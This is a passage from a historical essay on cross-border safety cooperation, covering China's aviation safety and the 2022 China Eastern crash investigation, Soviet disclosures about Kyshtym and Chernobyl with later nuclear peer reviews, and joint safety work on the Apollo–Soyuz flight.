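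The timing suggests that domestic enforcement made the larger difference. American training began in 1982, yet the safety record was dreadful in the early 1990s and deadly crashes continued into the 2000s. The Aviation Cooperation Program was only three years old when Boeing reported a tenfold improvement, so the programme cannot have caused most of it. But Yang could hardly have enforced good rules so quickly if China had first had to invent them. The Marron Institute, a research centre at New York University, similarly credited both an accountable official with a clear mandate and the willingness to copy rules that worked elsewhere. Newer aircraft presumably helped too. Nobody has separated these causes with data. Pasztor observes that safety worsened over the same years in Africa and parts of the former Soviet Union, but he does not say how much help those regions received, so the comparison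 does not settle the question.

Yasuda argues in *Explaining Policy Failure in China* that the experimental style of policymaking behind China's earlier successes is now failing in aviation, finance and food safety. Chinese regulators have at least become more independent of their American teachers. Chen reports in *Boeing not yet facing clear skies in China even as deliveries resume* that China was the first country to ground Boeing's 737 Max, in March 2019 after two crashes outside China, and the last major market to let it fly again.

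### The China Eastern crash of 2022

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from its cruising height into a mountain, killing all 132 people aboard. China led the investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, took part because American companies had made the aircraft and its engines. The NTSB sent three investigators to China, and Thomas (2022) reported that a small Boeing team was also going.

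The Americans received the most important evidence. AIN's *Cockpit Voice Recorder from China Eastern 737 Sent to U.S* (2022) confirmed that the damaged cockpit voice recorder was at the NTSB's laboratory in Washington by 4 April. The NTSB also helped to retrieve data from the flight data recorder and completed a report on it dated 1 July 2022. It did not publish that report, and the public saw nothing official from the recorders for almost four years, although Fortune (2022) and others reported within two months of the crash that the data pointed to a deliberate dive.

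According to *China Eastern MU5735*, an account in the aviation newsletter Fliegerfaust, an anonymous Chinese citizen requested the files in January 2026 under an American law on access to government records. The NTSB released its 33-page recorder report in response on 1 May. It showed that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet, and that the engines then slowed. A pilot has to pull these switches out of a locked position before moving them, so an accidental knock is very unlikely to have caused the change.

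The data also show the control wheel moving back and forth as the aircraft rolled. In *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle* (Associated Press, 2026), former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti said this looked like someone trying to counter the roll, though he did not think it was conclusive. The captain's and first officer's wheels move together, so the recording can't show whether two people were fighting over one wheel or each pulling on his own (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The flight data stopped at 26,000 feet, when the recorder lost power.

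The voice recorder kept running on its battery. Its recording might show who was in the cockpit and what they said, but the NTSB has not released a transcript because that decision belongs to China. Particle.news' *NTSB Data Shows Both Engine Fuel Switches Moved to Cutoff*, a news aggregator's summary, says the Americans recovered four cockpit recordings and sent them to the CAAC. Investigators from the two countries were still in contact two years after the crash. The released files include *Fwd* (Silva, 2024), a forwarded email from a Chinese correspondent to a member of the NTSB team, but the NTSB blacked out its substance.

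China's investigators have said they found nothing abnormal in the aircraft, the crew or the weather. International standards call on them to try to publish a final report within about a year. None is known to have been published, and Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) says the authorities have reportedly cited national security. By May 2026, China had given no update for more than two years. When Reuters asked about the American data that month, the CAAC did not respond and the foreign ministry declined to answer.

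This contrasts with November 2004, when Yang let American and other foreign investigators visit the crash site in Inner Mongolia within hours. A deliberate dive would not undo the improvement in training and maintenance, and China Eastern tightened its cockpit rules after the crash. But airlines elsewhere also have to decide, without the voice recording, who may be alone at the controls and how to help pilots who hide a mental illness for fear of losing their licences.

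## Nuclear power: what Soviet engineers told the world after Chernobyl

China has not explained the China Eastern crash, but it never denied that the crash happened. The Soviet government hid one nuclear accident for almost 32 years and gave a misleading cause for another, all while hosting visits by Western reactor engineers.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a nuclear weapons plant in the southern Urals. Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War* puts the contaminated area at 20,000 square kilometres, where 270,000 people lived. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported that about 1,000 square kilometres were contaminated, perhaps counting only the worst-affected land, and that 10,000 people were evacuated.

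The United States helped keep the accident secret. The CIA had a clear picture of it by 1960, but according to Rabl, the American authorities feared for the image of their own nuclear industry and did not want questions about their weapons plant at Hanford. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev made the explosion public in 1976, then worked out roughly where it had happened from the plants and animals that Soviet ecologists described in their journals.

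The other accident happened on 30 November 1975 at the Leningrad power station, in the first large reactor of the type later used at Chernobyl, the RBMK. It released radioactivity, and officials blamed a badly made fuel tube. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, a Soviet commission doubts this explanation. It argues that the reactor's design was at fault and that experts had understood this by 1976. Nobody told the managers of the other RBMK plants.

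American engineers had toured Soviet power reactors in the autumn of 1974, as the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Soviet power reactors--1974* (1975) records. A British nuclear industry mission was in the Soviet Union until 5 November 1975, less than four weeks before the accident, according to Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament. The two countries were exploring cooperation partly because the RBMK resembled a British design. A Soviet deputy minister led the return mission, which was due in Britain from 25 April to 6 May 1976. On 5 and 6 May, the last two scheduled days of the visit, a Soviet ministry adopted a resolution on weaknesses in the RBMK's emergency systems.

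American and Soviet teams exchanged further visits on reactor safety in early 1978, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protocol Memorandum of the Visit of the USSR Delegation* (1978). Probably none of these foreign visitors learnt the truth about Leningrad, since even the Soviet Union's own reactor operators had not.

### Vienna, August 1986

The Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 could not be hidden because its fallout crossed much of Europe. From 25 to 29 August, Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Soviet centre for atomic research, presented the accident at the IAEA in Vienna with a delegation of 28. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) counts more than 500 experts from 62 countries in the audience. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), by the British delegate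 Gittus, notes that they filled two rooms, one of which had only a television link. This reversed the usual delegation visit, since the engineers whose plant had failed travelled to their foreign colleagues, who could ask questions but could not inspect anything.

The delegation brought a detailed report, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). It explained that the staff had been testing whether a turbine, still spinning after they cut off its steam, could briefly power the reactor's pumps. The man in charge was an electrical engineer with no special knowledge of reactors, and the safety section of the test plan had been written "in a purely formal way". The plan called for 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. The power fell to 30, and the operators could raise it only to 200, but they went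 ahead with the test, with several safety systems switched off.

In the report, Soviet experts also admitted a weakness in the design. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer. In an RBMK at low power, more steam therefore meant more power, which boiled more water. They also gave figures for the release, including 10 to 20% of the caesium and iodine in the core, and described the firefighting, the treatment of 203 people with radiation sickness and the evacuation of 135,000.

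Few in the audience had expected the Soviets to disclose so much. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the report very frank. A British telegram from Vienna, available online in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017), described "serious and well-prepared presentations". Legasov was pleased with the "solidarity, rather than criticism", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain*.

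The explanation also suited the listeners. It blamed a few reckless people at one unusual reactor, which gave neither side much reason to investigate further. The Soviet report called the prime cause "an extremely improbable combination" of violations by the plant's staff. NZPA-Reuter's *Western experts rule out N-accident* reported at the time that Western experts went home convinced their own reactors could not have such an accident. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, later observed that the Western industry stressed how different its reactors were and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

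### How the emergency button could raise the power

The delegation had played down a flaw in the control rods. An RBMK had 211 of them, most of which entered the core from above. The upper part of a rod absorbed neutrons, and below it hung a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When operators raised the absorber, the graphite took its place and kept water out of most of the channel, so moving a rod had a larger effect on the power.

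The core was 7 metres high, but the graphite was only about 4.5 metres long. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. Pressing the emergency button then had these effects:

1. The rods started down at about 0.4 metres a second.
2. The absorbers began to enter the top of the core and reduced the power there.
3. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the 1.25 metres of water. For about three seconds, each rod was replacing an absorber with something that absorbed less, and the power there rose.
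4. The extra heat turned more of the cooling water to steam, which raised the power again.
5. The absorbers needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, far too long to stop a surge that took only a few.

A rod already more than 1.25 metres into the core had no water left under its graphite, so it did not have this effect. But on the night of the accident, the operators had raised nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running. The chain reactions in the top and bottom halves of the core had also become almost independent, so absorbers entering at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom. An operator pressed the button at 1:23:40, and three seconds later the power had passed 530 megawatts.

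The Soviet report did not mention this fault among the causes, but a specialist who read closely could have inferred it from a list of repairs two pages later. All RBMK rods would in future start 1.2 metres inside the core, which would prevent an increase in the "multiplying characteristics" of its lower part as the rods moved down.

The delegation had concealed the flaw in the control rods, but it had handed over data on the rods and on where in the core the power was concentrated. When Western groups put these data into their own computer models, some found that steam alone could not produce the surge the Soviet experts had described. They looked for another cause and found the flaw in the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference, in 1987.

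### Two verdicts from the same advisers

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) assessed the accident in INSAG-1, which it wrote in the week after the Vienna meeting, and revised that assessment in 1992 in INSAG-7.

| | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Operators' errors and violations, combined with features of the design | The reactor's design and poor safety practice throughout the Soviet industry, along with bad judgement by operators |
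| Emergency shutdown | Too slow to stop the surge | Probably added to the surge, perhaps decisively |
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it |
| Rods kept in reserve inside the core | Rules demanded the equivalent of 30, and operators broke them | The limit was 15. Operators broke it, but did not know that it affected emergency shutdown |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stopped | Would have saved the reactor if operators had not disabled it | Rules allowed them to disable it, and it might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
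| Emergency cooling switched off | A violation, though it did not cause the explosion | The chief engineer had approved it, as the rules allowed |

INSAG-1 relied heavily on what the Soviet experts said. The supposed ban on running below 700 megawatts came from remarks the Soviet experts made during the week of drafting. The advisers had not seen the evidence they needed to judge the plant's rules, and the IAEA conceded in 1992 that they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to work out alternatives. Like the Glasgow physicists in Moscow, the advisers in Vienna trusted what their colleagues told them, but the Soviet account of Chernobyl, though accurate in most details, was misleading about the main cause.

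Two Soviet committees supplied much of the new information. N. A. Shteynberg chaired one for the state safety inspectorate, and A. A. Abagyan, who had helped write the report that Legasov presented in 1986, chaired the other. Shteynberg's committee was harsher and found that the reactor had broken the Soviet Union's own design rules on many points.

INSAG still thought it reprehensible that the operators had changed the test on the spot when the reactor was plainly not in the state the plan required. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, whom a Soviet court had imprisoned for the accident, rejected even this milder criticism. He wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to forbid its use. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but his point is hard to answer. Specialists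 still disagree about whether the rods or the slowing pumps started the surge. INSAG thought this mattered little because the flaw in the rods could have caused the accident by itself.

### Who had known

Soviet engineers had measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania and, according to Shteynberg's commission, Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and announced that operators would no longer be allowed to fully raise more than 150 rods. Nobody put the limit into the operating instructions. According to INSAG, this was because people widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

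The Kurchatov Institute, where Legasov worked, had argued in 1976 for an additional, faster emergency system. After the accident, Soviet engineers built one that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds. They announced their main modifications within six weeks of the explosion, well before the Vienna meeting, which suggests they had understood the problem for some time. Foreign advice therefore contributed little to these repairs. The Soviet Union had the safety knowledge it needed, but the designers' knowledge had not reached the operators in the control room.

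Foreigners gained more from the meeting. They received data on a kind of accident they had previously studied only in theory or on a very small scale, and INSAG-1 introduced the phrase "safety culture", which the industry still uses. The Soviet Union lost surprisingly little by talking. Legasov's presentation won respect around the world, according to *Legasov suicide leaves unanswered questions*, which Nuclear Engineering International published after his death in 1988. The plant's staff suffered most from what he left out.

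### From a single meeting to regular visits

On 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the accident, the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum on the safety of civilian reactors. A joint committee ran working groups on subjects such as fire protection, severe accidents and the ageing of reactor vessels. Specialists from each country visited the other's plants.

Some Soviet knowledge reached the West. Neutrons gradually make the steel of a reactor vessel brittle, and Soviet engineers had learnt to restore it by heating the vessel in place. American specialists went to the Novovoronezh plant in 1991 to see how they did it. Americans tried the technique in 1996 at an unfinished plant in Indiana, but US power companies did not adopt it. The United States also provided help, as American regulators did to China's. The US Department of Energy eventually ran safety projects at the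 Leningrad plant, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Leningrad (Sosnovyy Bor) Nuclear Power Plant*.

The companies that ran reactors set up their own direct exchange through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its founding meeting in Moscow in 1989 and opened regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. It began with exchange visits between Soviet-designed and Western plants. In the early 1990s it added peer reviews modelled on those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American power companies had founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

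### How a peer review works

A peer review team typically has about twenty members, most of them operators, engineers and managers from other companies' plants. They study the plant's records beforehand and spend two or three weeks on site. They watch shifts in the control room, follow maintenance crews, walk through the buildings and interview staff at every level. They compare their findings with a common set of standards and discuss each problem with a counterpart at the plant, who can correct factual errors.

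Their report lists the plant's strengths and where it should improve. It goes to the plant and its owners, and WANO does not publish it. A smaller team normally returns about two years later to see what has changed. The reviewers can't fine anybody or close a reactor, so they depend on the managers' wish to look competent to their peers. They do see far more than Becker's party saw of the Soviet railways in nine days, and a host would find it much harder to rehearse every shift for a fortnight than to prepare a good demonstration for an afternoon.

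It is hard to show that these reviews prevent accidents. By the end of 2009 WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear power plant at least once, so no unreviewed plants were left for comparison. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a rough sign of how well a plant is run, have become much rarer since 1990, but over that time regulators also became stricter and operators replaced old equipment.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 exposed a gap in the reviews, which had mainly examined how people ran a plant and had taken its design for granted. Reviewers did not ask, for example, whether a sea wall was high enough for a tsunami. WANO then added some design questions to its reviews and aimed to visit each plant every four years. A review of the older kind at Chernobyl in 1985 would probably have found slack discipline but missed the flaw in the control rods' design.

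### Does secrecy protect bad operators?

Critics object that confidential reports let a badly run plant keep operating while its neighbours know nothing about its problems. The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports this objection. INPO had privately criticised its management for years, but the plant kept running until March 1987, when the American regulator closed it because operators had been sleeping on duty. Private pressure worked only after this public action, when INPO sent the company a scathing letter about its management and the two top executives soon left.

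The industry replies that staff would stop admitting mistakes if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A US federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992, when it let the nuclear regulator withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The IAEA's experience weakens the argument somewhat. The agency sends review teams to plants at governments' invitation and normally releases their reports after a few months unless the government objects, yet the invitations have continued. Plant staff may be more guarded with those teams than with WANO's, but outsiders can't compare the two sets of reports to find out.

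A reasonable compromise is to keep the interviews private but give the full findings to a regulator that can act on them. The same arrangement is worth considering for peer review between AI companies. It would not have helped much in the Soviet Union, where the ministries that built the reactors also controlled their regulators.

The war in Ukraine has put a different strain on WANO. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, took control of it. The Ukrainian and Russian operators had both belonged to WANO's Moscow centre. The Ukrainian operator moved to the Paris centre, and the Russian one remained a member. This allowed WANO to continue reviewing Russia's reactors, but it meant keeping a member whose parent company controlled another member's plant.

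## Apollo–Soyuz: preparing a joint flight, 1970 to 1975

Nuclear operators help one another because an accident at one plant discredits them all. The engineers who prepared the Apollo–Soyuz flight had a more immediate reason to share safety knowledge. An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit on 17 July 1975, and three astronauts and two cosmonauts worked together aboard them for nearly two days, according to NASA.

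The talks began in October 1970, when an American delegation went to Moscow to discuss docking equipment that both countries could use, so that either might rescue the other's crew. In January 1971 George Low of NASA proposed trying the equipment on the existing Apollo and Soyuz craft instead of waiting for future ones. President Nixon and Premier Kosygin approved the project at the Moscow summit of May 1972, which also led to the railway exchanges. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history of the project, describes two teams with different design philosophies. American astronauts expected to fly their ship themselves, and NASA tested a great deal in simulators on the ground. Soviet designers preferred to test in flight, and had built Soyuz to run automatically while the cosmonauts monitored it.

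While the two ships were joined, a fire, a leak or poisonous fumes in either could kill members of both crews. Astronauts visiting Soyuz would depend on Soviet seals and air, and in an emergency one of them might have to return to Earth in the Soviet ship.

Some dangers arose only because the two spacecraft would fly together. Soyuz used small explosive charges to separate its parts, and engineers feared that Apollo's radio beam might set them off. To judge the risk, they had to know the strength of the American beam and the sensitivity of the Soviet charges. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975) describes how NASA modified the antenna so that it would not point the beam at Soyuz. Soviet tests in November 1974 then suggested that the charges could withstand 100 to 1,000 times the expected power (a safety margin of 20 to 30 decibels).

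### Five working groups and 125 documents

The technical directors were Glynn Lunney for NASA and Konstantin Bushuyev for the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Under them, five joint working groups dealt with mission operations and training, guidance and docking aids, the docking mechanism, communications, and life support. Each group had a permanent chairman from each country and met three or four times a year, usually in Moscow or Houston. Between meetings the members exchanged documents and test results.

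By February 1975 the groups had finished at least 109 of about 125 documents specifying how the two countries' equipment would fit together. Interpreters helped write each one in English and Russian. The work had started slowly. After a session in July 1972, Pete Frank, an American group chairman, noted that "translations cannot be trusted" and that Russian took about twice as long to say as English. In 1973 Lunney complained to Bushuyev that Soviet documents kept arriving late, and that a safety report took six to nine months to prepare and negotiate.

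In these safety reports, each country assessed its own spacecraft for particular hazards, such as fire, loss of pressure, accidental firing of explosive charges and failure of the docking latches. NASA's safety office in Houston then did its own analysis of Soyuz. For loss of pressure, it listed every valve that opened into space and asked whether a crewman or a faulty circuit could open it accidentally, what would warn the crew, and how they could replace the lost air. When the office lacked a figure, such as the safety margin on a pressure tank, it put the question on the agenda of the next joint meeting.

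The Americans still had to take a good deal on trust. When the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reported, the docking system was almost the only Soviet flight hardware the Americans had examined closely. They had studied life-support equipment that the Soviets described as identical to what would fly, but they knew little about the seals between Soyuz's compartments. The flight plan partly made up for this, because Apollo would launch only after Soyuz was working properly in orbit. The cosmonauts would therefore have relied on those seals for two days before an American came aboard.

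Congress had set up the panel as an independent check on NASA's safety work after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Its members wanted to question Bushuyev in February 1975, and Lunney worried that this would feel like an inquisition. He asked the panel to imagine a Soviet safety board learning that the Americans planned to fly in pure oxygen even though a short circuit might start a fire. His interpreter worried about a misunderstanding, because Russian has one word, *bezopasnost'*, for both safety and security. He explained to Bushuyev that the panel had nothing to do with American intelligence, and Lunney put the questions himself.

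### Moving between two kinds of air

Soyuz normally carried ordinary air at sea-level pressure, about 760 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Apollo carried pure oxygen at 258 mm Hg, about a third of that pressure. Both atmospheres were safe to breathe, but it was unsafe to move quickly from Soyuz to Apollo.

A person living in ordinary air has nitrogen dissolved in the blood and tissues. Nitrogen accounts for about 600 mm Hg of air's total pressure of 760 mm Hg. If a cosmonaut went straight into Apollo, the nitrogen in his body would be at about 2.3 times the total pressure around him and could form bubbles, causing decompression sickness, which can lead to severe pain, paralysis or death. He could reduce the risk by breathing pure oxygen beforehand to wash out the nitrogen, but this would have taken up much of a short visit.

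Putting the same air in both ships would have been the simplest solution, but it would have provided too little oxygen. Apollo's cabin could not operate above 325 mm Hg, and for fire safety Soyuz's air could not contain more than 40% oxygen. At those limits, a shared atmosphere would have had only 130 mm Hg of oxygen. Air at sea level has about 160, and the two sides had set a minimum of 150 for Soyuz.

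In October 1972 the Soviet side offered to lower Soyuz's pressure while the ships were docked, which *The Partnership* calls an important concession. The agreed range was 490 to 550 mm Hg. At 520 mm Hg with 30% oxygen, nitrogen would account for 364 mm Hg, or 1.4 times Apollo's pressure instead of 2.3 times. The cosmonauts would also live at the lower pressure for more than a day before docking, gradually losing nitrogen. On a rehearsal flight in December 1974, the crew of Soyuz 16 reduced the pressure to 540 mm Hg within nine hours of launch and to 510 the next day.

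The docking module let crews move between the ships despite the remaining difference in their atmospheres. NASA built this small chamber as an airlock between the two ships, with a hatch at each end and its own tanks of oxygen and nitrogen. Astronauts going to Soyuz entered it from Apollo, closed the hatch behind them and added nitrogen until the pressure matched Soyuz's, then opened the other hatch. On the way back, they closed the hatch to Soyuz, lowered the pressure and restored the oxygen before entering Apollo.

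At the same talks, the Americans finally understood that no Soviet spacecraft had ever carried compressed gas, so a Soyuz crew had no emergency supply if the cabin leaked. The Soviet engineers agreed to develop one, as NASA had suggested. Americans later watched a test in Moscow in which the supply kept the pressure habitable for about 35 minutes with a 5 mm hole in the hull. Here, unlike in the railway exchanges, one side clearly adopted a safety measure that the other had proposed.

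### A docking mechanism that either ship could operate

Earlier docking systems had two different halves, a probe on one ship and a cone on the other, so two ships with probes could not join. The new mechanism had a matching ring on each ship, and either ship could take the active part:

1. The active ship extended its ring, while the passive ship kept its own pulled in.
2. Guides on the rings brought them into line, and latches on the active ring caught hold of the passive ship.
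3. Motors pulled the ring back and drew the ships together, until pins on each ship entered sockets on the other.
4. Hooks locked the two ships together and squeezed the seals between them.

The American ring moved on motor-driven cables and the Soviet one on motor-driven screws. Since only the surfaces that met had to match, neither country needed the other's full design. They exchanged the critical dimensions, and each agreed not to change any of them without the other's approval.

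Engineers tested scale models, then full-sized development units, and finally the docking mechanisms that might fly. The last joint tests took about eight weeks in Moscow in late 1974. Charles Harrington, a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, watched one week of them in November. Any of the two American and three Soviet mechanisms might be needed in July 1975, so the teams had to test all six pairings. The Soviet test director read each instruction in Russian from a manual an inch thick, an interpreter repeated it in English, and both sides recorded the result.

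The engineers had just found that an alignment pin could catch on the edge of its socket. The Americans proposed changing only their own pins and sockets, and the teams made the final change that week. Each side's mechanism might have passed every test at home and still jammed against the other's in orbit.

Harrington thought the Soviet engineers had copied much of their quality control from the Americans, including the layout of their record sheets. They had apparently not worked this way before and seemed to think it was a good procedure. In December, Soyuz 16 tested the Soviet mechanism in space, using a ring that imitated Apollo's. The crew captured, locked and unlocked the ring, then fired the explosive charges that would separate the ships in an emergency.

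### Soyuz 11: two years to a full answer

NASA had wanted an explanation of the Soviet Soyuz 11 accident since before the project officially began. On 30 June 1971 a recovery team opened the spacecraft after an apparently normal landing and found its three cosmonauts dead. They had spent more than three weeks in space, and some Western experts feared that weightlessness had fatally weakened their hearts.

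A Soviet commission announced on 12 July that the cabin had lost pressure, but did not explain why. When Robert Gilruth, the head of NASA's Houston centre, asked whether Apollo might have the same fault, the Soviet scientist Boris Petrov assured him that the defect was specific and could not affect Apollo. In December 1971 a Soviet engineer hinted privately that a valve was to blame. The following year Soviet doctors shared the autopsy results, which NASA's *US-USSR space biology report* summarises as lack of oxygen and gas bubbles in the blood. But in June 1973 a cosmonaut was still telling American reporters that the problem was in the seals of a hatch.

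Bushuyev gave the full account of the Soyuz 11 accident in Moscow in October 1973. When the descent capsule separated from the rest of the ship, 12 explosive charges fired together instead of one after another. The shock opened a valve that should have stayed shut until much later. The ship was 168 km up, and the loss of pressure killed the crew within about 30 seconds. The cabin reached a vacuum three and a half minutes after separation and stayed that way for nearly 12 minutes.

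Soviet investigators had worked this out from the firing of the ship's thrusters, which had counteracted the push of the escaping air, and from traces of explosive powder in the throat of the valve. Specialists in Houston calculated that the explanation fitted the telemetry, the measurements the ship had radioed to the ground. The Soviets had also supplied those measurements, so the calculation showed that their account was consistent but didn't independently prove it. It was still much stronger evidence than Petrov's assurance, because a false story would have had to fit the readings second by second.

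*The Partnership* reports that Bushuyev apparently had to persuade many people at home to let him tell the Americans so much. By then Soviet engineers had redesigned the valve, made it easier to close by hand, weakened the charges and given the crew pressure suits. They had tested the changes on two unmanned flights, and in September two cosmonauts flew the modified ship as Soyuz 12. American advice therefore played no part in the repair. American specialists had thought all along that the fault posed no real danger while the ships were docked. Bushuyev's disclosure mainly gave them a reason to believe him the next time something went wrong.

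Petrov was less candid at the same meetings. Low asked him about two other spacecraft that Western newspapers had reported as failures that year. Petrov replied that Salyut 2 had been a test with no plan to send a crew, and that Cosmos 557 had nothing to do with manned flight. In fact both were space stations built for cosmonauts, and Salyut 2 was a military one. Both had failed before a crew could board, and the joint flight did not depend on either of them.

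### Soyuz 15 and the launch abort of April 1975

In August 1974 Soyuz 15 failed to dock with the Salyut 3 space station and landed at night after two days. Lunney discussed the flight with Bushuyev by telephone the day after its launch, and at length in Moscow over the following weeks. According to the joint minutes, the flight had been a test of automatic docking equipment that Apollo–Soyuz would not use, and the Soviet side had planned the night landing. General Vladimir Shatalov, who ran cosmonaut training, repeated this to reporters in Houston.

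The claim that mattered most to NASA was true, since Apollo would make the approach in July 1975. The rest was misleading, because the cosmonauts had been supposed to live aboard Salyut 3, another military station. As with the two failed stations of 1973, Soviet officials were more truthful about equipment the astronauts would depend on than about the rest of their programme. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel noticed part of this pattern, remarking that the Soviets gave information when somebody could show that joint safety required it.

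On 5 April 1975 a rocket carrying two cosmonauts failed a few minutes after launch. Bushuyev briefly discussed the failure with Lunney by telephone on 8 April and gave him a detailed briefing in May. A faulty relay had fired some of the explosive latches between two stages too early, which disabled others and left the spent stage partly attached. The next stage's engine then pushed the rocket off course, and at 10 degrees of deviation an automatic system separated the spacecraft, which landed in waist-deep snow 1,800 km from the launch pad. The cosmonauts endured nearly 14 times the force of gravity but survived.

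Bushuyev explained that the rockets for the joint flight had a new relay and a changed circuit, which made this failure impossible, and that the new model had flown ten times. Ten successes alone would be weak evidence, since a rocket that fails one flight in five has about a one in ten chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The circuit change was a better argument because it removed the cause of the failure. NASA's engineers reviewed the explanation but did not help repair the rocket, unlike the American specialists who studied Chinese launch failures in the 1990s.

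The full account of Soyuz 11 had taken more than two years to reach NASA, but this one took little more than a month. Growing trust was probably one reason, and another was that the joint launch was only weeks away.

### Baikonur and what remained secret

In October 1973 Petrov promised that American specialists could visit the cosmonauts' training centre, the mission control centre outside Moscow and the Baikonur launch site as necessary. Frank toured the control centre that month. It stood behind a high wall with guards at the entrances, but inside, his hosts offered to open any door along the corridor. He recalls in *The Partnership* that they went out of their way to show they were withholding nothing.

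The astronauts did not go to Baikonur until 28 April 1975, when they saw the Soyuz they would visit in orbit. The cosmonauts had seen Apollo at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida two months earlier. In May, 16 Americans tested their radio equipment and the docking targets at Baikonur. Low followed with a small group to inspect the rocket, both Soyuz spacecraft and the launch pad. He wrote that his hosts answered all his questions about the rocket. But when he asked how many rockets had taken off from the pad, he got two answers, 100 and 300.

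The Soviet government controlled the Americans' access to people as carefully as their access to places. According to declassified documents described by The Space Review, an online magazine, the organisations involved had to list the employees who would deal with Americans, take them off military work and coordinate security with the KGB. The organisations never identified Bushuyev as a member of the design bureau that built Soyuz. He didn't tell the Americans anything about his past until May 1975, when they visited the Baikonur cottage of Sergei Korolev, the chief designer he had worked with since just after the war.

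Soviet officials offered to tell NASA about the launch of Soyuz 16 five days ahead if the agency kept the date from the press. Lunney replied that he would rather not know, because NASA could not help track the flight while hiding it from American reporters. He learnt of the launch after it had happened.

The Americans also kept some of their opinions private. In June 1975 Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, told a Senate subcommittee that he doubted the Soviet Union could properly manage two manned missions at once. His opinion became public only when a senator had part of the testimony declassified.

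### Senator Proxmire's objections

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin was the project's most persistent critic in Congress. After Soyuz 15 he asked NASA for a complete safety review of Soyuz and warned it not to risk astronauts' lives for diplomatic benefits. After the launch abort he counted five of 18 Soyuz flights with some kind of failure, including two that had killed four cosmonauts. He asked the CIA for its own assessment.

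In January 1974 the magazine Aviation Week, drawing on conversations with several astronauts, reported that Soyuz was in some areas less capable than the first American manned spacecraft. The report offended the Soviet side, and Lunney told his staff to stick to facts when they talked to the press. He and his colleagues did not yet fully understand how Soyuz's controls worked, and Soviet engineers gave the astronauts another briefing in June.

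Proxmire's count was a fair criticism of the Soviet programme, but most of the failures could not have harmed an American. A launch abort would have left Apollo on the ground, and the joint flight did not use the automatic docking system that had failed on Soyuz 15. Loss of pressure during descent, the fault Bushuyev had explained in the greatest detail, was more serious because an astronaut might have had to return in Soyuz in an emergency.

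On 2 July 1975 Proxmire published Duckett's warning and urged NASA to wait until two cosmonauts already aboard another space station had come home. James Fletcher, the head of NASA, replied the next day that he saw no reason to delay. Bushuyev had promised separate control centres and teams for the two missions, with priority for Apollo–Soyuz if both needed the same ground station. NASA calculated that this would happen only twice, once for about half a minute and once for about a minute and a half. Time's *Appointment in Space* reported that critics in Washington also objected to the cost.

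On the eve of the launch, Proxmire cited CIA findings that some technology had already reached the Soviet Union, and that the Soviets had benefited mainly from the chance to observe American management. The quality-control procedures that Harrington saw in Moscow are consistent with these findings. Such procedures were both safety and capability knowledge, because they made the docking safer but could also help a factory build more reliable missiles. How far they spread beyond the joint project is unknown. NASA had limited how much docking technology it revealed by sharing the interface instead of the whole design, but it could hardly work beside Soviet engineers for three years and hide how it organised its work.

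### From 1975 to the space station

Hope of a common rescue system faded after the flight. Apollo never flew again, and Soviet crews went back to the probe-and-cone docking system. In 1977 the two countries agreed to study sending the American space shuttle to a Soviet station, but relations worsened and they dropped the plan. The United States let the underlying space agreement expire in 1982, in protest at martial law in Poland. For the flight's tenth anniversary, three senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, to study whether the two countries should resume cooperation in space.

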